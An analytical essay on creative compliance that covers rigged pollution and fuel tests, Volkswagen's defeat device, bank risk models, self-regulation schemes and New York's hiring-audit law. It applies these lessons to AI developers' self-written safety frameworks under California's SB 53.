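Many American air monitors have taken a sample only once every six days, on dates that EPA publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested whether polluters and local officials took advantage of this schedule. Ground monitors record nothing on their off days, so he used satellite measurements of particles in the air over the same places to compare monitored with unmonitored days.

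The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, by an average of 1.6% according to Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute*. Weekly patterns in traffic or factory work are unlikely to explain the difference, because monitoring on a six-day cycle falls equally often on each day of the week over time.

A gap of 1.6% is small, but an area near the legal limit may need only a small improvement to meet it. The penalties for exceeding the limit include stricter controls on local factories. Zou found that the drop in pollution on monitored days was largest in high-pollution periods, when a city was most at risk of failing. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the areas with the largest gaps tended to have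 a lot of mining and wood product manufacturing. This evidence does not show which factories, if any, changed their schedules.

A factory can cut production every sixth day, when the air is sampled, without breaking any rule. But officials use those samples to estimate air quality on the other days, so they can underestimate the pollution people breathe.

Local governments that run their own monitors can also choose when to switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, compared gaps in the monitors' records with days when the same governments had warned residents to expect bad air. One monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Equipment has no obvious reason to fail more often when officials forecast pollution,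 though any single missing sample could be due to an innocent failure.

### Official and real fuel use in Europe

European carmakers had more control over their tests. In 2009 the EU adopted a standard requiring new cars to emit an average of no more than 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2015. Each model's figure came from a laboratory test, and a car's carbon dioxide emissions are almost proportional to the fuel it burns. So a carmaker could meet the standard by making its cars more efficient or by getting better test results from the same cars.

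Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' actual fuel use with their official ratings, using records from Dutch drivers who paid with fuel cards and entered their mileage when they filled up. Before the EU standard, cars used roughly 10% more fuel than their official ratings, and the gap was fairly stable. It then widened quickly, and models from around 2014 used about 50% more.

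A car with an official rating of 5 litres per 100 kilometres uses 5.5 litres on the road if the gap is 10%. If the carmaker lowers the rating to 4 litres but the gap grows to 50%, the car uses 6 litres. Its rating has improved by a fifth, but it uses slightly more fuel than before. The actual cars did not necessarily get worse like this one, but much of the improvement in their ratings did not occur in real driving.

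Under the old test, carmakers could test a car without its heavy optional equipment, pump up the tyres, start with a fully charged battery and use the tolerances for temperature and speed in their favour. Many of these choices were within the rules, or at least not clearly outside them. Changes in how people drove can't easily explain the results, since they would have affected older models too.

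Reynaert and Sallee found that car buyers were better off overall in most of their simulations, even though gaming the test misled them about fuel costs. Gaming was cheaper than real engineering, and carmakers passed on some of the saving in lower prices. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra carbon dioxide, which the standard was supposed to reduce. The EU began replacing the test with a more realistic one in 2017. In 2024 the European Commission reported that new petrol and diesel cars still emitted about 20% more on the road than in the new test, and that plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much as in the test.

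### Volkswagen and the thermal window

Volkswagen went further than careful test preparation by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the official test from signs such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The EPA made this public in September 2015. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

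This plainly broke the law. American and EU law both prohibited a "defeat device", a part or program that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving. The cars passed the test using equipment that the rules specifically banned.

Many carmakers also used a subtler design called a thermal window. Diesel engines can send some of their exhaust gas back through the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature and so produces less nitrogen oxide. Carmakers programmed their engines to recirculate less exhaust when the weather was too cold or too hot. They argued that recirculating exhaust in the cold leaves deposits that clog the valve and can eventually damage the engine. EU law allowed a defeat device if it was needed to protect the engine "against damage or accident" and for the car to operate safely.

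One of the disputed temperature windows came from the software update Volkswagen issued after the scandal to remove the program that recognised the test. The German vehicle authority approved the update, but the new software ran the exhaust recirculation fully only between 15°C and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The official laboratory test took place between 20°C and 30°C, so recirculation still ran fully during the test. The new software was much easier to defend than the original program because it responded to the weather in the same way everywhere, without needing to recognise a test, and there was a real engineering concern behind it.

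The EU Court of Justice read the exception narrowly. In December 2020 it ruled that "damage" meant sudden and exceptional damage, and that gradual clogging and ageing were part of an engine's normal life. In July 2022 it applied this reading to the 15°C to 33°C window. A carmaker could rely on the exception only if the device was strictly necessary to prevent an immediate risk of engine damage serious enough to endanger people while driving, and the carmaker had no other technical solution when designing the car.

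The court added that even a device that met those conditions would be unlawful if it had to operate for most of the year in normal driving, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban. Average temperatures in Germany and Austria are well below 15°C, so the window would have reduced the emission controls for much of the year.

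## Do precise rules cause creative compliance, or does a firm's attitude to rules?

Volkswagen could fit its new temperature window around the official emissions test because regulators ran the test within an exact temperature range. British companies could design orphan subsidiaries because the law set the threshold at half of the equity. Cases like these suggest that precise rules cause creative compliance by showing firms exactly where to stop. If so, lawmakers could prevent much of it with broader wording. McBarnet thinks the wording is only half of the explanation and the other half is how people regard the law. Other scholars doubt that firms and regulators even agree on what a rule requires.

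### The costs and benefits of precision

Precise rules have advantages, which Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, set out in economic terms. Lawmakers who write a precise rule decide what people must do before anyone acts, whereas under a principle, which Kaplow calls a standard, a judge or official decides afterwards. Lawmakers have to work out the right conduct only once to write a precise rule, but under a principle each firm, adviser and court has to work it out again. A precise rule is therefore worth the effort of writing when the same situation comes up often.

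Suppose a precise rule costs a government £1 million more to write than a principle, but saves a firm £500 in legal advice each time it applies. The rule pays for itself after 2,000 uses. A payroll tax rule would reach that number within days, but a rule for a type of merger that happens twice a year would take a thousand years. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

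In *Formalism in the Tax Law*, Weisbach (1999) argued that tax planning changes this calculation, because a rare transaction may become common. Suppose a tax code mistakenly gives a saving of £100,000 on a peculiar transaction that ten companies happen to make each year. The government loses £1 million, which is hardly worth a new law. But if advisers notice the mistake and 10,000 companies rearrange their business to make the transaction, the government loses £1 billion. A precise tax code therefore has to cover rare transactions as well as common ones, and each new provision creates new boundaries for advisers to study. A principle can leave rare transactions to the courts, because no company can be sure of keeping the saving.

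John Braithwaite (2002), in *Rules and Principles*, claimed that principles can be more certain than precise rules. He accepted the usual view that precise rules are more certain when the conduct is simple, stable and doesn't involve large sums of money. In a complex and changing field with large economic interests, however, firms keep finding gaps and lawmakers keep filling them, until there are so many provisions that nobody can predict how they will combine. Braithwaite proposed making the principles binding and using detailed rules only as non-binding guidance on how to apply them. A firm that followed a detailed rule but defeated the principle would then lose its case.

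Some firms avoid precise rules, but that does not defeat the economic case for precision. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, accepted that tax schemes get round simple rules, but pointed out that more detail may discourage manipulation. For example, one more provision about common ownership could have stopped large companies from splitting their land to qualify for the American irrigation subsidy. Extra detail works less well when lawmakers cannot foresee how firms will avoid the rule next, as with the British employers who switched from shares to wine.

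Firms can exploit principles too. If a factory must install whatever pollution controls are reasonable given their cost, its managers can exaggerate the cost, which they know better than the regulator does. They would not have that excuse under a fixed limit on emissions. Julia Black of the London School of Economics recounts that supporters of principles-based regulation hope firms will spend less effort on box-ticking and creative compliance. Critics complain that firms cannot tell in advance what the regulator will accept, and that regulators can punish them retrospectively.

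### Law as material to be worked on

McBarnet accepts much of the case against precision, but she denies that the law produces creative compliance by itself. Every law has weak points, because lobbying leads to compromises, legislators cannot foresee every situation and drafters make mistakes. But someone has to exploit them, and that requires the attitude that the law is "a material to be worked on" rather than a legitimate policy to carry out.

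If precision is the only cause of creative compliance, a broad rule should end it. The history of the orphan subsidiary favours the view that attitude also matters, because avoidance continued after Parliament replaced the exact numerical definition with a broad one. The new definition depended on whether a company "actually exercised control", and pairs of companies formed 50-50 joint ventures and claimed that neither partner did.

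Attitude could also explain why people respond so differently to the same rule. The old definition of a subsidiary caused no trouble when a company was content to show investors everything it controlled. McBarnet makes a similar point about the detailed examples that firms often ask for when they face a broad principle. Regulators worry that these examples will become precise rules, but she thinks this would matter much less if firms were less likely to use the examples to escape the principle.

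She concluded that regulators have to change how people think about law, as well as the law itself. When she wrote, the British tax authority was planning to promote paying tax as a "badge of good citizenship", and its Australian counterpart was making a similar appeal. She doubted that appeals for compliance would be enough, because a company with a clever scheme already calls itself compliant. The appeal would have to be for compliance with the law's purpose, and reach lawyers and accountants too.

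This account is plausible but hard to test. McBarnet's evidence comes from interviews and from cases where firms did avoid the law. It is good evidence of how avoiders work, but it does not show how many firms had the same opportunity and declined it, or whether those firms thought differently. The argument also becomes circular if the only evidence of a firm's attitude is its scheme, because the attitude then can't explain why the firm used the scheme. Internal documents like Lehman's can help by providing separate evidence of the firm's attitude.

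Attitude is also hard to separate from competition. If a company's rivals look stronger because they keep debts out of their accounts, a finance director who dislikes the practice may copy it anyway. Orphan subsidiaries were common enough in Britain to suggest that they had become normal business, not the work of a few unusually cynical managers. She does write about a shared culture as well as individual attitudes, but a culture sustained by competition might respond better to a rule that binds every rival than to an appeal to good citizenship.

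### Disagreement about what a rule requires

Picciotto (2005), in *Constructing Compliance*, argues that people often don't know what a rule's wording and purpose are, although anyone who talks about obeying one while defeating the other assumes that they do. He thinks it is normal for people to understand a rule differently and to sincerely believe that their own reading is the true one. When he informally asked a handful of people which expenses employees could deduct from their taxable income, the answers varied significantly, even among tax researchers. So a taxpayer who has tried to comply may look like an avoider to a tax official.

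Picciotto's objection draws on a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart argued that a rule has a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. Fuller asked whether the ban would stop veterans from placing a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to decide whether the ban applies without considering what the ban is for. If purpose matters even in the clearest cases, people who disagree about a rule's purpose may also disagree about its core.

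In an earlier draft, also called *Constructing Compliance*, Picciotto (2004) applied this to the Vestey brothers, who imported beef to Britain from Argentina. Britain taxed the worldwide profits of companies controlled from Britain, while the Vesteys' competitors in Chicago sold large amounts of beef in Britain but paid almost no tax there. The brothers moved their headquarters to Argentina in 1915. Sir William Vestey told a royal commission that he would rather live in London and only wanted "equality of taxation with the foreigner".

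The government gave him no such assurance, so the brothers took legal advice and set up a trust in Paris. They returned to London and leased their overseas ranches and freezing plants to a British company, which paid its rent to the trust. The trust held the income for their families, but the brothers kept the power to direct how the trustees invested it. In the 1930s Parliament passed very broad provisions taxing British residents who still had "power to enjoy" income from assets they had transferred abroad. The tax authority claimed £4 million from the brothers for the years 1937 to 1941.

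The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim in 1949. It held that the power to direct investments at most let the brothers borrow from the trust on commercial terms, which was not the kind of benefit the law covered. It also noted that they held the power jointly, whereas the law referred to the power of a "person", in the singular. A literal reading therefore defeated deliberately broad wording.

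Picciotto agrees that the Vesteys were tax avoiders, but thinks it is misleading to describe the dispute only as a game. Players of a game agree on its rules, whereas the Vesteys thought Britain had no right to tax profits earned abroad. Several judges accepted their legal arguments, and countries had not yet settled on a principle for dividing the taxation of an international business. Picciotto thinks disputes like this one helped to create the principles.

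The best reply is that people can agree on what a rule is for and still disagree about whether it is fair. Sir William knew that Britain wanted to tax his worldwide profits, and he objected to that. The Paris trust made sense only as a way to prevent it. The trust could defeat the rule's purpose even if the tax was unjust and the brothers were right to avoid it.

A firm's conduct can also show what it understood. Lehman accepted worse terms for Repo 105 than for ordinary loans, mainly to make its balance sheet look better. When British employers started paying bankers in wine, their reason was not an unusual view of what counts as pay. Picciotto's objection is much stronger when the firm might have done the same thing without the rule, or when lawmakers never settled what the rule was for. The seed producers who avoided Europe's rules on genetically modified crops may be an example.

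### Shared meaning in nursing homes

Picciotto still sees a use for rules, but he thinks regulators have to build a shared understanding of them. An earlier study by John and Valerie Braithwaite, *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), shows that this is possible even with very broad wording. It examined the 31 standards that Australia introduced for nursing homes in 1987. One required a "homelike environment" and another that staff respect residents' dignity. At first the Braithwaites agreed with critics who considered the standards too vague to apply consistently.

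To find out, they sent an independent nurse into each of 50 homes at the same time as the official inspectors. The nurse and the inspectors did not discuss the standards until both had rated the home. Their total scores for the homes had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They gave the same rating for the homelike environment in 88% of homes. The people running the homes seem to have understood the standards in much the same way. When 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors on an average of 92% of the standards.

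American inspectors worked with far more detailed rules and agreed much less. State and federal teams found a total of 437 deficiencies in 20 Wisconsin homes, but only 8% appeared on both lists. In Tennessee, a second team cited just 25% of the regulations the first team cited. The highest agreement was 58%, in a study where both teams visited 13 homes together.

These numbers exaggerate the contrast. The American figures count only the problems that both teams found, whereas the Australian ones also count cases where both were satisfied. The two Wisconsin inspections were also about a month apart. Still, the Braithwaites' observations of more than 100 inspections suggest that the number of rules was a real cause. Most American inspectors had to check over a thousand state and federal regulations, which nobody could keep in mind. They often decided how bad a home was and then looked for a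 regulation to cite. One inspector said they used about 10% of the rules repeatedly. Lawmakers had added detail partly to limit inspectors' discretion, but having so many rules to choose from gave inspectors more of it.

This supports John Braithwaite's claim that principles can be more certain than precise rules. The study measured whether inspectors agreed, not whether homes tried to get round the standards, so it does not show that principles prevent creative compliance. The agreement also took a lot of work. Governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups negotiated the standards together, 93% of directors of nursing attended a course on them, and inspectors explained their ratings to each home's managers. The Braithwaites thought inspectors from different Australian states would agree less. They also cautioned that such consensus had existed only in "one little domain of regulation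 for a very short period of history".

### Auditors, executives and simulated firms

Accounting offers more direct evidence on avoidance. In *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) surveyed 253 auditors at one of the largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 occasions when they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings, that is, to make its profits look higher, lower or smoother than they really were. Managers tended to structure transactions to fit the accounting standard when it was precise, but when it was imprecise they tended to skew a judgement instead, such as an estimate of future losses.

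Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers had used the method that suited the standard. This makes sense, because auditors can't easily object to a transaction that passes a numerical test, or prove that an estimate within a plausible range is wrong. Broader wording therefore seems to change how managers manipulate their accounts, but may not stop them. The survey could not establish which kind of standard leads to more manipulation overall, because it relied on auditors' memories, missed attempts they had not noticed, and did not count the times managers could have manipulated the accounts but chose not to.

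*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) isolated the effect of wording with an experiment in which experienced finance executives decided how a company should classify a lease. At the time, a company had to show the asset and the debt on its balance sheet if the lease was close to a purchase, but could leave out an ordinary rental. American rules set numerical tests, one of which treated a lease as a purchase if it lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life. The international standard referred to "the major part" of that life. A lease lasting 74% of the asset's life would therefore count as a rental under the American test, but calling it a rental would be much harder to defend under the international wording.

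Executives who worked with a less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment. This is good evidence that precision itself can encourage creative compliance, because the experimenters controlled the wording. But the executives were making one decision about an imaginary company. Real companies have years to study a broad standard with their lawyers and accountants, and McBarnet expects creative compliance to start once they have done so.

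The third piece of evidence comes entirely from simulation. Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated markets of 80 firms to study what happens when regulators write rules that computers can read. Each firm chose among seven strategies, from exceeding the requirements to openly breaking them. Firms learned by trial and error which strategies paid best, and sometimes copied a successful rival. The legal limit on a firm's risk was 0.58, and a firm counted as just inside the limit if its risk was between 0.535 and 0.58.

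On average, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the line when the rules were ambiguous. With clearer, computer-readable rules, the share rose to 41.1%, or from about 29 firms in each market to about 33. The share that the regulator measured as just inside the line rose much more, from 28.1% to 40.3%, partly because clearer rules also made the measurements more accurate. Real regulators could likewise mistake better measurement for a change in behaviour.

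The result shows that clearer rules could plausibly draw firms towards the line, but not how strongly they do so in any real industry, because the costs and profits of each strategy were invented. The simulation also assumed that clearer rules would let firms adjust faster and copy each other more. In follow-up runs where clearer rules only gave firms a more accurate signal, the share just inside the line was 0.376, so roughly four-fifths of the increase depended on those two assumptions. The share of firms that broke the rule outright also rose, from 0.223 to 0.271, so clearer rules did not simply replace outright breach with creative compliance.

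The simulation also bears on McBarnet's second cause, although it was not designed to test it. The firms all treated the law as one more influence on profit, with no sense of duty towards it. More than a third of them settled just inside the line even when the rules were ambiguous, and precise rules raised that share by about four percentage points. In the simulation, at least, the firms' motives mattered more than the clarity of the rules.

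### When precision, attitude and oversight matter

The evidence suggests that precise rules encourage creative compliance most when a firm can easily change the form of what it does without changing the substance. A company can shorten a lease from 75% to 74% of an asset's life at almost no cost, but a driver can only stay under a speed limit by driving slower, so an exact limit does little harm. Precision also matters more when a firm could gain enough to make it worth searching for a way around the rule. Kaplow's case for precise rules still looks right for ordinary, frequent conduct where avoidance gains little.

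The evidence on attitude is weaker. A firm's attitude would explain why some firms kept looking for ways around the rules after lawmakers broadened the wording, but so would the money they stood to gain. Separating the two would require comparing firms that face the same rule and could gain the same amount but regard the law differently, which none of these studies does.

Oversight seems to matter for both kinds of rule. In He's simulation, updating the rule did not reliably reduce the clustering, and left the share just inside the line at 0.409. The share fell to 0.380 when the regulator also varied its audits at random and stepped in when it saw signs of harm, without carrying out more audits on average. Most of the reduction in harm came from stepping in.

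How well a principle works depends even more on who applies it. The Vesteys escaped a broad law because the judges read it narrowly. The Australian inspectors made vague standards work by discussing each one with the homes. The executives in the lease experiment may have been cautious because auditors and regulators could later disagree with them. A firm that decides for itself whether it has met a broad duty has much less reason to be careful.

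## What changes when a firm writes the rules it must follow?

British companies had to study Parliament's definition of a subsidiary before they could find a way around it, but a company that drafts its own rules can leave a loophole in them from the start. There is still a serious case for letting companies write rules, and one of the best-known versions comes from a criminologist whose research on corporate crime drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives.

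### Enforced self-regulation

Twenty years before he defended binding principles, John Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a scheme that would work as follows:

1. The government makes each company write rules suited to its own business.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment.
3. The company sets up its own inspectors, and government officials check that these inspectors are independent and tough.
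4. Anyone who breaks the approved rules commits an offence.

If managers overruled the company's chief inspector, the inspector would have to report it to the regulator, and failing to do so would be a crime.

California's SB 53 follows this scheme in having companies write their own rules and letting the state penalize them for breaking those rules. It leaves out official approval, public comment and government checks on the companies' inspectors. It protects whistleblowers, but this is weaker than making it a crime not to report violations.

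Braithwaite argued mainly that governments can't afford enough inspectors. He had visited an Australian drug factory where the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. The American parent company sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week. Company inspectors also had powers that officials lacked. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff would dismiss a reading of 80% strength as a mistake and write down 100%, so he slipped weak samples into their work to see whether they reported them.

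He also thought the rules themselves would be better. A rule for a whole economy has to be very long or very vague, whereas a rule for one company can be short and exact. A company accused of failing to give "true and fair" accounts can usually find an eminent accountant to defend it. If the company had written its own accounting rules and a regulator had approved them, a prosecutor would only need to show that the company had broken them. The company could also change its rules quickly when its technology changed, and its staff would find it harder to dismiss the rules as foolish.

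Parts of the scheme already existed. American coal mines wrote their own roof-support plans, which a regulator approved. After a roof fall killed a miner, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company went to prison for 60 days for failing to follow the company's plan. Chrysler departed from the specifications it had given the government when it applied to sell its cars. It argued that the cars still met federal emission limits, but a court upheld the penalty for the departure itself.

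The closest precedent for SB 53 is an American rule on oil spills. Companies that stored oil had to write a spill-prevention plan and have an engineer certify it. The EPA looked at the plan only if a spill occurred, but a company that had departed from it could owe $5,000 a day. Braithwaite noted that this went further than his own proposal, because the government was enforcing private rules that no official had approved. SB 53 also has the government enforce such rules, but it does not require an engineer to certify them.

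### Braithwaite's doubts about his own scheme

Braithwaite listed nine weaknesses. Several concerned cost, since regulators would have to read thousands of rulebooks. He thought this was manageable because mine officials could approve most plans in a couple of working days, although an unusual one might take 30. He also worried about cosy deals between companies and local officials, and about whether courts would accept privately written law.

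The weakness closest to creative compliance was that companies would write rules to help them evade the spirit of the law. They might leave out a rule they were supposed to write, or slip in a provision without the regulator realising what it allowed. Their lawyers would certainly spend more time on the draft than any official could. Braithwaite conceded that there was "no satisfactory answer" to this. He suspected that a company's own simple rules would be no easier to evade than the government's complicated ones, because complexity is the usual reason prosecutors fail. But he thought only evidence could settle the question.

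That reply assumes an official reads the draft. Under SB 53, a developer can publish a weak provision, so it has no need to hide one from a regulator.

People who read early versions of the article worried most about the company's inspectors, who work for the managers they are supposed to restrain. Braithwaite replied that in some American drug companies he had seen, the quality director signed off each batch, and only the president could overrule that decision, and only in writing. Few presidents would risk being personally responsible for injured customers to save one batch. He admitted that managers could still punish awkward inspectors in smaller ways, by refusing their travel requests or giving them bad offices.

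His evidence on this point is encouraging but narrow. A drug company loses customers if it sells defective medicine, so its inspectors and managers often want the same thing. The inspectors would be in a weaker position if the danger were mainly to people who weren't customers and caution meant falling behind a competitor.

### Where self-written rules make sense

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, asked when a government should make firms study their own risks and write a plan, an approach they call management-based regulation. Regulators can instead specify the equipment a firm uses or limit the harm it causes. They can set a limit if they can measure the harm cheaply, or specify the equipment if firms are much alike and their technology is stable. Requiring a plan makes most sense when the harm is hard to measure and the firms differ from one another or change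 quickly.

Food safety fits this description. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable food may have to leave the factory before the results arrive. Factories also vary too much to all follow one set of instructions. Since the 1990s, American regulators have therefore made meat and fish processors identify the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, and record whether they stay within it.

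This approach also suits AI development. The technology changes within months, and officials can't judge a developer by counting catastrophes, just as they can't judge a chemical plant by counting explosions. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for managing AI risk this way because fixed barriers are unrealistic for such a technology.

A firm bound by its own plan has a reason to plan badly. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of finding an improvement that would save the firm $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then make the firm spend $2 million on it. The study's expected value falls to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, so the firm would rather not do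 it.

A government that requires a firm to study its own hazards can't easily ensure that the study is thorough. As Coglianese and Lazer point out, a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would probably miss and that would be expensive to fix. These are the hazards for which the government most needs the firm's expertise.

Massachusetts avoided part of this problem by requiring companies to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities said they had carried out at least some of their projects anyway. This worked because using fewer chemicals often saved money. Where a safeguard costs a firm more than the firm gains from it, Coglianese and Lazer expect the government will have to enforce both the planning and the result.

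Even then, officials have to be able to judge a plan, and in the early American food programmes they often struggled to do so. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year. In about half of the visits, the production line chosen for inspection wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply. Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials at the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans.

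### Banks that calculate their own risk

The best measurements of what firms do with this kind of freedom come from banking. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under Basel II, an international agreement introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the risk of each loan, and those estimates determined how much capital they needed.

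The calculation multiplies the loan by a "risk weight" and then by 8%. For a loan of €100 million:

| Risk weight | Calculation | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €100 million × 100% × 8% | €8 million |
| 60% | €100 million × 60% × 8% | €4.8 million |

A bank that can justify the lower weight frees €3.2 million of capital without changing the loan, enough to support about €67 million of further lending at the same 60% weight. The reform was meant to tie capital requirements to risk, so that a bank would benefit from making a safer loan. But a bank could gain just as much from a lower estimate of the same risk.

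Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a way to tell these apart. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 chose to use their own models. Supervisors had to approve each model before it could affect a bank's capital requirement, so the banks moved their loans to the new system in stages over several years. During that time, two banks might lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, with the estimate already affecting one bank's capital requirement but not yet the other's.

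Both banks were estimating the same thing for the same company in the same year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical company, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The safer-looking loans were no safer. In every year from 2008 to 2012, companies defaulted more often than the approved models had predicted. The banks also charged an average of 8.8% interest on these loans, compared with 7.9% on the loans that had not yet moved, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans had reflected actual defaults.

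A financial crisis began during this period, and any honest forecaster might have underestimated defaults. But the crisis can't explain why two banks disagreed about the same borrower in a way that matched their incentives. Three further comparisons also point to incentives:

- The error was proportionally largest for the loans that banks rated safest, where a small cut in the estimate saved the most capital. Banks reported an average default risk of 0.06% for these loans, and 0.53% of them defaulted.
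- Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company.
- The gap between capital and actual losses was wider under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

The underestimates were worse for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. The banks do not seem to have simply lowered their estimates for old loans once the new system applied to them, which supervisors would probably have noticed. One possible explanation for this difference is that models leave room for judgement about matters such as the quality of a company's management, and bank staff may have had less reason to record their doubts. Behn and colleagues stress that they were not describing outright fraud. A bank could use an approved model, follow the procedure and still defeat the purpose of the rule, although the rules also required estimates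 to be reasonably accurate.

American research on bank trading found something similar. Banks estimate how much their trading portfolios could lose in a day, typically choosing a figure that losses should exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times a year. If losses exceed it much more often, the estimate was too low. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its own estimates substantially more often in the following quarter. The paper's first draft, from 2014, reported that this happened three times as often after a fall of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a figure usually varies.

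Turbulent markets can both reduce a bank's capital and make large losses more likely, so the researchers also examined a point in the Basel rules where the benefit of underreporting suddenly changes. The results supported the view that banks were trying to save capital. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared banks that had lent jointly to the same borrowers, and again the banks with less capital reported lower risk.

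These studies count against Braithwaite's scheme, because the German banks had the official approval he relied on. Supervisors required each model to have been in internal use for at least three years, and banks had to check the models against actual defaults every year. Regulators have since limited how far a bank's own models can reduce the capital it must hold. AI developers face much weaker checks. Their mistakes are also harder to measure, because a supervisor can eventually count loan defaults but not the biological attacks that a safeguard prevented.

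### When having a procedure counts as compliance

Courts could correct a firm that reads its own rules too generously, but research on American employment law suggests that judges can also adopt firms' idea of compliance.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what an employer had to do to avoid it. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, formal evaluations and grievance procedures. Most large employers eventually adopted these, and having them began to look like obeying the law. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the procedures worked. They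 were most likely to do so when the employee had little power or support.

In some of these cases the employer may well not have discriminated, and the judge ruled correctly but for the wrong reason. The study measured how judges reasoned, not how much discrimination they missed. Its findings still matter for AI frameworks, which use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate". A judge deciding what those words require may have little to compare a framework with except other developers' frameworks. If the whole industry adopts a weak safeguard, judges may come to see it as the proper standard.

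In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) was more sceptical about companies' motives. American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an internal compliance programme. A company can cheaply copy the visible parts of a good programme, such as a code of conduct and a training course, and outsiders struggle to tell the copy from a good programme. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduced misconduct, and argued that many may be mainly window-dressing.

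Braithwaite had met company inspectors who regularly won arguments with their managers, so some compliance programmes work. But his inspectors had real power, and the regulator would test them under his scheme. Krawiec worries that the law rewards companies for having a programme before anyone has tested it.

### A hiring law that lets employers decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen at an even earlier stage, when a firm decides whether a rule applies to it. Since July 2023 the city has enforced the law, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

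The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's detailed rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer might use software to score 1,000 applicants, tell its recruiters to give the score no more weight than the CV, and conclude that the law does not apply. Someone looking at the employer's website could not tell how much weight the recruiters actually gave the score.

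Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. Missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some probably used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Employers made that decision privately, so the researchers could not tell whether they were obeying the law, practising creative compliance or simply breaking it, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

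The published audits also reported surprisingly good results. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8, and American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Readers can't tell from the published audits whether the tools were fair or whether employers with worse results stopped using them or decided that they did not have to publish.

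SB 53 is clearer than New York's law about which companies it covers. But when a developer decides that its model is below a threshold, outsiders may see as little of that decision as job applicants see when an employer decides that New York's law does not apply.

### Three predictions for AI frameworks

AI developers might behave better than banks and employers, because some of their leaders say they fear the harms their frameworks address, and a catastrophe would damage the company as well as the public. But developers compete hard, and delaying a model can be expensive. The research supports three predictions, some more strongly than others.

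**Developers will read the scope and thresholds of their frameworks in their own favour.** The German bank studies support this well, and Local Law 144 is consistent with it. It would count against the prediction if developers usually treated doubtful cases as covered, or if independent experts with the same evidence reached the same conclusions. A single favourable reading is weak evidence, because an honest developer will sometimes resolve a doubt in its own favour.

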